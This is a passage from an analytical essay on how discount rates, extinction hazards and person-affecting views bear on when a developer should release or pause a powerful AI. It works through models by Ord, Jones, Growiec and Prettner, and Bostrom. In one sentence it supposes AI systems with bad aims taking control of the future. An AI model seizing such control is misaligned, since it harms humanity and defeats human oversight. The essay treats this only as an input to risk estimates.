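| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Very large gains therefore require a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. Thorstad doubts we have good reason to expect this. One argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have on reducing pollution. He replies that new technology causes most of the danger, that safety technology can itself be dangerous, and that countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to others. Another argument is that settling other planets will protect humanity. That would help against asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A pandemic or a hostile AI could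 probably reach a nearby colony.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because the question is too large for the paper. For an AI developer, this is a serious omission. Even without that possibility, his argument makes little difference to the release decision. If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, the expected future is about 500 years, and a year's delay is justified if it cuts the launch risk by at least 0.004 percentage points, compared with 0.002 points at Stern's hazard rate.

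### The chance of lasting safety

Thorstad's critics reply that a lasting safe state can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 5% chance that it will then fall to 0.1% per century and a 95% chance that it will stay at 20%. Removing this century's risk gains 200 centuries in the first case and one in the second, so the expected gain is about 11 centuries, more than nine-tenths of which comes from the unlikely case.

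*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives several reasons to take the safe case seriously. The danger of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist, but superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity has to survive only once. It may also be impossible to build. A benign superintelligence might suppress other threats. The essay estimates a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but describes this as a subjective judgement.

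*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes a similar calculation in reply to a related paper by Thorstad. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would avoid the others for long enough to achieve it, then prevention is about 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. This reduction is small if the future could contain 10^52 people, as one estimate suggests.

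Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that such probabilities need evidence. The largest estimates assume that risk is very high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He does not accept a probability of 1% for this combination, or even one in 100,000. He argues that we can imagine countless other dramatic futures, including one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, and that most of them must have tiny probabilities because only one can happen. Chappell responds that the 1% was only an illustration, and that calling the time of perils hypothesis "inconclusive", as Thorstad's paper does, does not come close to showing that its probability is negligible.

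The critics are right about modest versions of the hypothesis. If the risk could fall to 0.1% after this century, the safe case contributes most of the expected gain once its probability exceeds about 0.5%. Putting the probability below that would be overconfident, since humanity survived for most of its history with only natural risks, which Ord estimates to be even lower. Thorstad has the better case against estimates that depend on a million safe years and an enormous population. Those claims are much stronger, and even a small probability for them needs to be defended.

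### The paradox of doom

Extinction risk may also affect how willing people are to invest in the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models this with two constant hazards. Each person faces the same yearly chance of dying, m, whatever their age, and humanity faces the extinction hazard, h. People in the model discount the future only because of these two hazards.

A selfish person in this model discounts at about m + h, because either their own death or extinction ends their consumption. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts at h alone, provided the population is constant, because a new person replaces each one who dies. They still discount for extinction because it leaves no descendants. With an individual death rate of 1.25% and Stern's hazard, the selfish person's discount rate is 1.35% and the altruist's is 0.1%. If both come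 to believe that h is 1%, the selfish person's rate rises to 2.25% and the altruist's rises tenfold to 1%.

These rates depend on what people believe about the hazard, whatever its true level. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. They suggest this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics and making AI safe.

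The model's assumptions imply greater impatience, but they do not support the conclusion about prevention, because the model contains no decision about prevention and nobody in it can change the hazard. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. This exception is large, since anyone considering paying for prevention presumably thinks it might work. Growiec and Prettner also say that governments currently act as if the hazard were about zero. A government that believes there is no risk has no reason to spend money on reducing it, so recognising the risk should make it more willing to pay.

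The paradox is more convincing when someone can remove one danger but not the others. If a developer cuts its launch risk by half a percentage point, the gain is worth five years of everyone's wellbeing when the background hazard is 0.1% a year, but only six months when it is 1%. This is Thorstad's result again, though even the smaller gain far exceeds the loss of a week.

### Uncertainty about the rate itself

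So far we have treated the hazard and the discount rate as known. Uncertainty about the right rate makes the distant future count for more, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Averaging discount rates gives a different answer from averaging discount factors, and Weitzman argues for averaging the factors because they are the weights that outcomes receive.

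Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% and will not change. A pound a century from now is worth 36.8p today if the rate is 1% and 0.1p if it is 7%, so its expected value is 18.4p. That is about ten times the 1.8p it would be worth at the average rate of 4%. The single rate that gives a value of 18.4p over 100 years is about 1.7%.

| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective yearly rate |
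|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 61% | 3% | 32% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 14% | less than 0.001% | 7% | 1.3% |
| 400 | 1.8% | almost zero | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The effective rate falls towards 1% because, after a century, nearly all the expected value comes from the case where the rate is 1%. From then on the average weight falls by only about 1% a year. Weitzman's proof generalises this to any number of possible rates. The rate at a given date is an average in which each possible rate counts in proportion to its probability multiplied by its discount factor. As time passes, the higher rates count for less and the average approaches the lowest rate.

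Instead of using this averaging method, we could average what a pound invested today will be worth at the later date. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the effective rate then rises towards the highest possible rate. Most economists who have worked on the puzzle since favour a declining rate, though they disagree about why.

### What kind of uncertainty this covers

Weitzman was writing about uncertainty over the future return on capital, which depends partly on the pace of technological progress. As Arrow and colleagues explain, this uncertainty makes the effective discount rate decline over time only if a low rate in one year makes low rates in later years more likely. If the rate were drawn afresh each year, with equal chances of 1% and 7%, high and low rates would mostly cancel out and the effective rate would stay at about 4%. Historical data suggest that low rates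 do persist, but the speed of the decline depends on the statistical model. In one pair of models fitted to two centuries of American bond yields, the effective rate falls from 4% to 2% within 100 years if interest rates follow a random walk, but takes 300 years to do so if they tend to return to an average.

Uncertain economic growth has a similar effect through the Ramsey rule. Arrow and colleagues give an example with no pure time preference, a curvature of 2, and average growth that is equally likely to be 1% or 3% a year. In this example, the discount rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after three centuries.

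If one economist thinks ρ should be zero and another thinks it should be 3%, their disagreement is ethical, and no future observation of the economy will prove either right. Arrow and colleagues therefore treat differences in values separately from uncertainty about facts, and combining several people's rates needs its own justification.

A developer that measures both sides of its decision in wellbeing can ignore the return on capital and the growth rate, but it still needs the extinction hazard, to which Weitzman's arithmetic also applies. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's hazard is at least ten times too high. If Stern's 0.1% a year and a lower rate of 0.01% are equally likely, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, compared with less than one in 22,000 at Stern's rate alone. Humanity's expected future is then 5,500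 years, so the cut in risk that justifies a year's delay falls from 0.002 to about 0.0004 percentage points. Gollier's objection does not apply here, because averaging is the correct way to combine probabilities of survival.

This kind of declining rate is also time-consistent. If humanity survives another 1,000 years, that will be evidence of a low hazard. The probability of the lower figure should then rise from 50% to 71%, which reduces the expected hazard from 0.055% to 0.036% a year. Someone planning today already applies that lower rate to year 1,000, because the plan matters in that year only if humanity has survived, so the planner and the survivors agree on the rate.

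### Why doubt is not a preference for the present

A discount for extinction disappears once we know that people will be alive at the date in question, unlike pure time preference, which would apply even if we knew exactly what was going to happen.

General doubt about forecasts does not justify a discount rate, because a poor forecast can be too low as well as too high. If a developer thinks a year of safety work is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.1 or 0.9 percentage points, the expected cut is 0.5 points, the same as if a 0.5-point cut were certain.

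Parfit's advice to count uncertainty directly also helps avoid counting it twice. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its system will cause a catastrophe in fifty years, having already allowed for how unreliable such forecasts are. If the developer then discounts the risk by 2% a year because the future is uncertain, it treats the risk as if it were 0.37%.

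## When the discount rate cancels out and when it reverses the answer

So far, we have assumed that users lose only one year of benefit when a developer holds a system back for a year. But a year's delay could also leave an economy slightly behind where it would have been in every later year, and if the developer cancels the system, users lose the benefit for good. When the lost benefit is permanent, the discount rate has less influence on the decision, and sometimes none.

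### A benefit that lasts for ever

Suppose holding costs users b every year from now on, and a catastrophe would destroy v every year. At a discount rate of ρ, the endless loss of b has a total weight of b/ρ today. If the catastrophe would also start now, its weight is v/ρ. Holding is right when Δ, the cut in risk, times v/ρ exceeds b/ρ. Both sides contain the same ρ, which cancels:

Δ > b/v

If b/v is 0.02, the developer should hold only if holding cuts the risk by more than 2 percentage points, whether ρ is 0.1% or 10%. A background extinction hazard doesn't change this threshold either, because it adds the same amount to ρ on both sides of the comparison. For a one-off loss at ρ = 1%, the threshold was only 0.02 percentage points. It is 100 times higher here because, at that discount rate, a loss repeated every year forever is equivalent to 100 years of undiscounted losses.

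The rate matters again if the benefit starts now and the catastrophe comes T years later, since the delay shrinks only the catastrophe:

Δ > (b/v)e^(ρT)

For a catastrophe 50 years away, the threshold is about 3.3 points at ρ = 1% and 24 points at 5%, a sevenfold difference. The difference was 37-fold when users lost only one year of benefit.

### Ord's general result

Ord (2024), in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, works out how far this cancellation extends. Let d(t) be the discount factor at date t, n(t) the number of people alive and u(t) the wellbeing of a typical person. The value of the future is then:

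V = ∫ d(t) n(t) u(t) dt

Suppose a new technology would multiply everyone's wellbeing by k at every date. The future would then be worth kV. If humanity survives the development of the technology with probability s, and extinction has a value of zero, the gamble is worth skV. It breaks even with the present course when skV = V, or s = 1/k. The largest acceptable one-time risk is therefore:

x = 1 − 1/k

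A technology that doubles wellbeing justifies a risk of up to 50%. One that raises it by 2% justifies a risk of 1.96%, which is almost the 2 points found above. (The small difference arises because a catastrophe would also destroy the new benefit.)

Neither d(t) nor n(t) appears in the answer. The answer is therefore the same whether the discount factor falls at a constant rate, levels off or takes any other shape, as long as V is finite. It is also the same whether the population grows or shrinks, and whether we add up everyone's wellbeing or use the average at each date. Later extinction risks don't change the answer either, provided the technology does not affect them.

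Ord admits that the result is disconcerting for very good technologies. It implies that if AI could make life ten times better, a 90% chance of extinction would be acceptable. But this compares developing the technology at that risk with never having it, and there may be a safer way to get it. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells one for a dollar.

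A reader commenting on Ord's post objected that most AI catastrophes would not cause extinction, since humans or AI systems with bad aims might take control of the future instead. If the catastrophe leaves a fraction q of the value the future would otherwise have had, the acceptable risk becomes (k − 1)/(k − q). With k = 2, the acceptable risk rises from 50% to 56% if q is 0.2, and falls to 33% if q is −1, meaning the resulting future is as bad as the present course is good. The discount rate still cancels as long as q is the same at every date.

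Ord points out that the rate does not cancel when a developer can have the same benefits later at lower risk. Suppose AI would improve life so much that nearly all the value of the future comes after the launch. A month's delay then reduces the present value of the future by about the monthly discount rate, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than that. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) derives the same threshold for companies that follow a common rule. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a month's delay must cut the hazard by 0.25% a month. The earlier formula for a one-off loss also gives this threshold, because Δ > (b/v)ρ becomes Δ > ρ when b is nearly as large as v.

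### How long to run a dangerous AI

Ord was generalising a result by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but could end humanity, and asks how long society should run it.

Running the AI for τ years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−hτ), where h is now the yearly extinction hazard from the AI itself. To keep the model simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount for ever. With a constant population of N people who start with consumption c₀, expected wellbeing is:

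e^(−hτ) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gτ))

Consider the effect of one more year. Each person faces an extra chance h of losing everything, which costs h × u(c). In return, consumption grows by a fraction g. If u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings, the gain is g × c × u′(c). The factor N/ρ multiplies both the cost and the gain, so it cancels. (The rate also drops out of the stopping condition in one model of a race between companies.) Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, or:

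v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/h

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is separate from the v used earlier. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000, so v(c) starts at 6.

If the AI produces growth of 10% a year at a hazard of 1%, g/h is 10. Society should therefore keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ.

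| Curvature (γ) | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, yearly wellbeing is 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. The value of a year of life is also 6 + log c, so it rises from 6 to 10 only when log c reaches 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, yearly wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however much consumption grows. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption rises by 57%.

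With log utility, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a surprisingly small gain in expected wellbeing of 12%. Survivors' wellbeing rises from 6 to 10, but with a 67% chance of survival, expected wellbeing is only 6.7.

At a hazard of 2% a year, g/h is 5, which is below the current value of a year of life, so society should stop at once, whatever the curvature. This becomes the answer once the hazard passes about 1.7% a year. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations, and nobody can estimate the hazard well enough to tell them apart, so the model gives little practical guidance to someone with log utility.

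People's incomes also affect their answers. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would run the AI at any hazard up to 4% a year. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse even 1%.

The curvatures in the table are well within the range experts use. At 1.25, the median philosopher's figure in the survey by Nesje and colleagues, the same formula makes a 13% chance of extinction acceptable. The median economist's figure was 1, which raises the acceptable chance to one in three, but the economists who chose it would probably not accept that risk, since they were answering a question about rich and poor generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that people's willingness to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another may not be a good guide to how much existential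 risk humanity should accept.

### Adding time and longer lives

In a richer version of the model, Jones includes growth over time and compares a world that adopts AI with one that never does. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI, and with AI it either grows at 10% a year or becomes unlimited immediately. Adoption carries a one-time risk, x, that everyone dies.

When the birth rate exceeds the death rate, more people will be alive later, which partly offsets ρ. The discount rate for total wellbeing, R, is now ρ minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets ρ minus the birth rate at 1% and the death rate at 1%, so R is 2%.

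With γ = 2, each person's yearly wellbeing is again 7 − 1/c. If consumption grows at g, the discounted total for each person alive today is:

7/R − 1/(R + g)

Without AI, the total is 325. With 10% growth it is 341.7, so adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate to 0.5%, R falls to 1.5% and the total rises to 458, which raises the maximum acceptable risk to 29%.

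| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to unlimited consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk by only a few percentage points, because wellbeing is already close to its ceiling. Halving the death rate raises it much more. Longer lives add years of wellbeing, which is also what extinction takes away, so the ceiling does not shrink the gain. At γ = 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values of γ.

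### Why less discounting can raise or lower the acceptable risk

The discount rate no longer cancels out in this version, and its effect can go in either direction. Jones lowers ρ minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, which reduces R without AI from 2% to 0.55%. The figures below are for γ = 2 and unlimited consumption.

| | R = 2% | R = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
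| Death rate halved | 30% | 91% |

When the death rate stays the same, AI takes wellbeing straight to its ceiling of 7, for a total of 7/R. The total without AI is lower by 1/(R + 0.02). The acceptable risk is therefore:

x = (1/7) × R/(R + 0.02)

The extinction risk worth accepting falls as the discount rate R falls. Unlimited consumption raises wellbeing by 17% at the start, from 6 to the ceiling of 7. After a century of ordinary growth, people without AI would be 7.4 times as rich, and their wellbeing would be only about 2% below that ceiling. A planner who discounts less gives more weight to those later years, when AI would add almost nothing to wellbeing but extinction would still eliminate all of it.

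Lower mortality has the opposite pattern. Because the birth rate is fixed, cutting deaths by half a percentage point a year makes the population grow half a point faster forever. After a century it is 65% larger than it would have been, and after five centuries it is 12 times as large. Leaving consumption aside, the acceptable risk is 0.5% divided by R, or 25% at R = 2% and 91% at R = 0.55%. It is higher at the lower rate because less discounting gives more weight to the centuries in which the extra population is largest.

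Ord's k, applied to the wellbeing of the whole population, explains all these cases. If the technology multiplies wellbeing by the same k at every date, the discount rate cancels out. Less discounting lowers the acceptable risk if k starts high and shrinks towards 1, and raises it if k keeps growing.

For a technology that removes other dangers, k also grows. If AI ended Stern's background hazard of 0.1% a year and did nothing else, humanity's survival advantage would grow every year. The acceptable one-time risk would be 0.1%/(ρ + 0.1%), which is 2% at ρ = 5%, 9% at 1%, and 50% at 0.1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by producing solutions sooner or making people rich enough to pay for more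 safety. Jones's richer model leaves out this possible benefit of AI.

Growiec and Prettner find the same reversal without any change in mortality. They compare 1.75% annual growth without AI to faster growth under AI. With log utility and 5% growth under AI, lowering ρ from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 5.5% to 45%. Log utility has no ceiling, so it keeps rising as AI's proportional advantage grows over a very long time. With γ = 2, the same change in ρ lowers the acceptable risk from 0.0005% to 0.0001%.

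Those last figures are thousands of times smaller than Jones's because the two papers scale wellbeing differently. The published results imply that Growiec and Prettner start with consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. At γ = 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Hardly anyone behaves as if a year of life were worth that much, so Jones's figures are the better guide to how much risk is acceptable. The choice of scale does not affect whether patience raises or lowers the acceptable risk.

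They also consider an AI that brings fast growth and then certain extinction at a later date. In this case, a lower discount rate always makes the planner require a longer delay before extinction. With log utility and 30% growth, a planner with ρ = 5% would accept the AI if extinction came at least 30 years later. With ρ = 0.2%, the planner would require at least 267 years.

### What happens to births

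The 91% figure depends on the birth rate staying the same while lifespans double. If births fell to match the lower death rate, R would not change, and the acceptable risk would return to 4.9% with 10% growth, or 7.1% with unlimited consumption. Each person would live twice as long, but fewer people would be born, so the longer lives would not increase total wellbeing. Most people alive today would still consider a longer life a gain, and longer lives are central to Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch, which counts only present people's interests.

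Jones defends the result with an example in which the population does not grow forever. The same number of people are born each year, and AI doubles their lifespan from 100 to 200 years. The population eventually doubles, so a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. This shows that the result does not require endless population growth, but the example still assumes a fixed number of births. The doubling also takes a century. Allowing for that wait, and assuming that people already alive also live to 200, the acceptable risk rises as ρ falls, from about 17% at ρ = 5% to 39% at ρ = 1%, but never exceeds 50%.

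AI might also increase the number of births. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a LessWrong post, replaces the birth and death rates with a single rate of population growth. The acceptable risk is 30% in the original model and 52% if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. With fast enough growth, the planner would accept almost certain extinction. To prevent this, the post gives extra people less value when the population is already large. In the most cautious version, the acceptable risk is 8%, and faster population growth barely changes it.

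Large risks are therefore acceptable in Jones's model mostly because it counts additional people at full value. Someone who thinks creating more people is good in itself can accept those risks, but a developer should not cite the 29% figure as if it followed from the value of longer lives alone.

### Extinction as a sum of deaths

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people instinctively consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

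This instinct has a good reason behind it. In the model, losing a tenth of the population leaves every later generation a tenth smaller. A real population would probably recover, as populations have after past plagues and wars, but it could not recover from extinction. Growiec and Prettner make the related point that evolution should favour more caution about dangers that strike everyone at once than about equal dangers that strike individuals separately.

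We can measure how much this matters by multiplying the loss from extinction by a factor λ. If a safe launch raises the value of the future from V to kV, the acceptable risk becomes (k − 1)/(k − 1 + λ). In the case with 10% growth and halved mortality, k is 1.41, and λ = 1 gives Jones's 29%. The acceptable risk falls to 17% if extinction is twice as bad as the sum of its deaths, and to 3.9% if it is ten times as bad. The discount rate doesn't determine λ, which depends on what we think humanity would lose beyond those lives.

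### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Society can also pay to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

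Spending a year's GDP would be wasteful if it did little to reduce the risk. In the model, the best level of spending depends on three quantities:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

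The full calculation gives a much higher figure because it assumes spending is more effective. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People discount by 1% a year, γ is 2, and the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

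The discount rate has a fairly small effect here. If it were 5% a year instead of 1%, with the value of life unchanged, the same equations would give spending of about 11% of GDP. Discounting applies only to the ten years before the catastrophe, because the $10 million figure already covers the rest of a person's life. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

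Spending nothing can also be the right policy. In the baseline, this would be the case if the extinction risk were 0.1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

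These percentages depend on the ranges that Jones chose. He drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2%, and allowing it to reach 10% raises average spending to 20.7% of GDP. The economist Danial Lashkari, discussing the paper at a conference, praised its boldness and simplicity but stressed the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. The most doubtful input is probably the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much the risk falls when spending on AI safety approaches a year's GDP.

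## Counting only people alive today

Jones's spending model gives no weight to future generations, but it still implies that a large share of GDP should be spent on making AI safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts only living people, but he concludes that they may have good reason to launch a very dangerous AI soon. The conclusions differ mainly because the AI Bostrom considers could cure ageing, so any delay would mean the deaths of people who could have lived for centuries.

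### How this differs from a high discount rate

On the person-affecting view, when making a choice we should consider only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. Creating someone who would have a good life is permissible but, other things being equal, never required. Human extinction would, on this view, be bad for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse.

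A high discount rate also makes the distant future matter less, but in a different way. For a girl who is five today, the person-affecting view without pure time preference gives her wellbeing at 65 full weight, whereas a ρ of 3% gives it 17%. For a child who will be born in two years only if a developer holds back its system, the person-affecting view gives no weight, whereas the 3% rate gives the start of the child's life 94%. Bostrom combines the two approaches in some of his models.

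Launching a powerful AI would soon change who meets whom and when they have children, so nearly everyone born more than a few years later would exist only because of the decision. In practice, the person-affecting view therefore counts few people beyond those alive today. The view is also controversial, and Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) that every version of it has implausible implications when a choice affects who will exist.

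### Launch now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence, broadly an AI far more capable than any human, and never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a one-time risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

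(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Any risk below about 97% meets this condition. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe.

Discounting lowers the limit a great deal, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. Yearly mortality, m, adds to ρ just as the extinction hazard does, so a whole life of quality q is worth q/(m + ρ). Let m₀ and m₁ be mortality before and after a successful launch, and let k be how many times better each year of life becomes. The acceptable risk is then:

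x = 1 − (1/k) × (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)

The table uses Bostrom's mortality figures of 1/40 and 1/1,400. He publishes only the first row, and the others follow from his assumptions.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 93% |

At ρ = 3%, the shorter life is worth 18 undiscounted years and the longer one 33, so the launch less than doubles the value of a life instead of multiplying it by 35. At very high rates, a person cares about how good the next few years will be and hardly at all about how many will follow, so the limit approaches 1 − 1/k, which is Ord's formula for a technology that improves every year of life by the same factor.

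As in Jones's model, longer lives can justify a large risk, but here the result does not depend on additional births. The acceptable risk varies with how much people value very long lives. Bostrom notes that few people would stake their life on a coin toss for the chance to double its length. He therefore gives extra years less value the more of them a person already expects, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. With ρ = 3% and a doubling of quality of life, this lowers the acceptable risk from 72% to 61%. The right curvature for such long lives is largely a guess, because nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

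### When to launch

A developer can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that this work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime and the survivors get the benefits later. His formula for the best date can be rearranged into a rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

x × (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + a)

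Here x is the acceptable risk from the launch-or-never choice, and a is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. (A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a = 0.105.) If safety work doesn't reduce the risk, a is zero and the threshold is x. The faster safety work reduces the risk, the lower the risk the developer should wait for before launching.

Discounting affects this threshold in two ways. A higher ρ lowers x because the extra centuries of life count for less, which favours waiting for a safer launch. It also raises the second factor because impatient people lose more by waiting for a better life, which favours launching sooner. The first effect is always larger if life becomes longer but no better, so discounting then delays the launch, but it brings the launch forward if life also becomes much better. In the table, the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the risk remaining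 at launch is in brackets.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Best wait, same quality of life | Best wait, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years (19%) | 9.2 years (19%) |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years (17%) | 7.7 years (22%) |
| 3% | 11.3 years (15%) | 6.7 years (25%) |
| 5% | 12.5 years (13%) | 5.7 years (28%) |

Discounting delays the launch when k is below 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/a and brings it forward when k is above that threshold. In this example the threshold is about 1.23, so discounting brings the launch forward if life becomes more than 23% better. If safety work cut the risk by only 1% a year, life would have to become more than 3.4 times as good. If it became only twice as good, discounting would still delay the launch. With an initial risk of 80%, for example, a 3% discount rate would then lengthen the best wait from 13 years to 27.

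If safety work is making progress, a better life after launch never justifies launching regardless of the risk. Even if that life were infinitely good, a developer with ρ = 3% and safety progress of 10% a year should wait until the risk fell to 34%, because a better life after launch also makes it more important to survive the launch.

The best wait is short when safety progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. With an initial risk of 20% and no discounting, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 8 months at 10%, 2.6 years at 50%, and 9.5 months at 99%.

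In the model, a plan to wait is time-consistent. If a developer should wait three years, the remaining wait after one year is two years, because the risk falls while the threshold stays the same. One reader of the paper had worried that the developer would instead be told every year to wait another three years.

A more serious problem is that constant mortality exaggerates the harm of a short delay. An average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. But Bostrom's own figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today have a low risk of dying now and will have a much higher risk when they are old. With no discounting and a low launch risk, a year's delay in the model must cut the launch risk by about 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. With the actual number of deaths, it must cut the risk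 by only about 0.7 points.

The developer in the earlier examples, whose year of safety work cuts the risk by half a percentage point, should therefore release its system if a safe launch would certainly cure ageing, although the decision is close. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. About as many people now die from all causes in 15 months.

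### A short pause before deployment

Safety work may go faster once researchers can study the system they intend to deploy, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has artificial general intelligence (AGI), the step before superintelligence. In the second, a developer has AGI but has not deployed it widely. His baseline assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

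With ρ = 3%, a doubling of quality and the curvature of 0.26, a developer that already has the system should launch at once if the initial risk is 1%. It should pause for about four months if the risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. These pauses all end just as safety progress slows down, so they largely reflect the lengths Bostrom chose for each period. A 1.3-year pause roughly halves the risk, so a system that started at 50% would still have a 26% chance of killing everyone.

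If developers can also shorten the first phase, the model often favours doing so. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety work in the meantime would lower it by 10% a year. The best plan is to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The only drawback of speed in the model is the safety work that developers skip, so it leaves out the danger that hurrying would make them careless or provoke rivals to hurry too.

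Safety tests let a developer adjust the length of the pause based on what it learns. In Bostrom's model, the developer starts out unsure how dangerous the system is, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the baseline scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster safety progress, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk.

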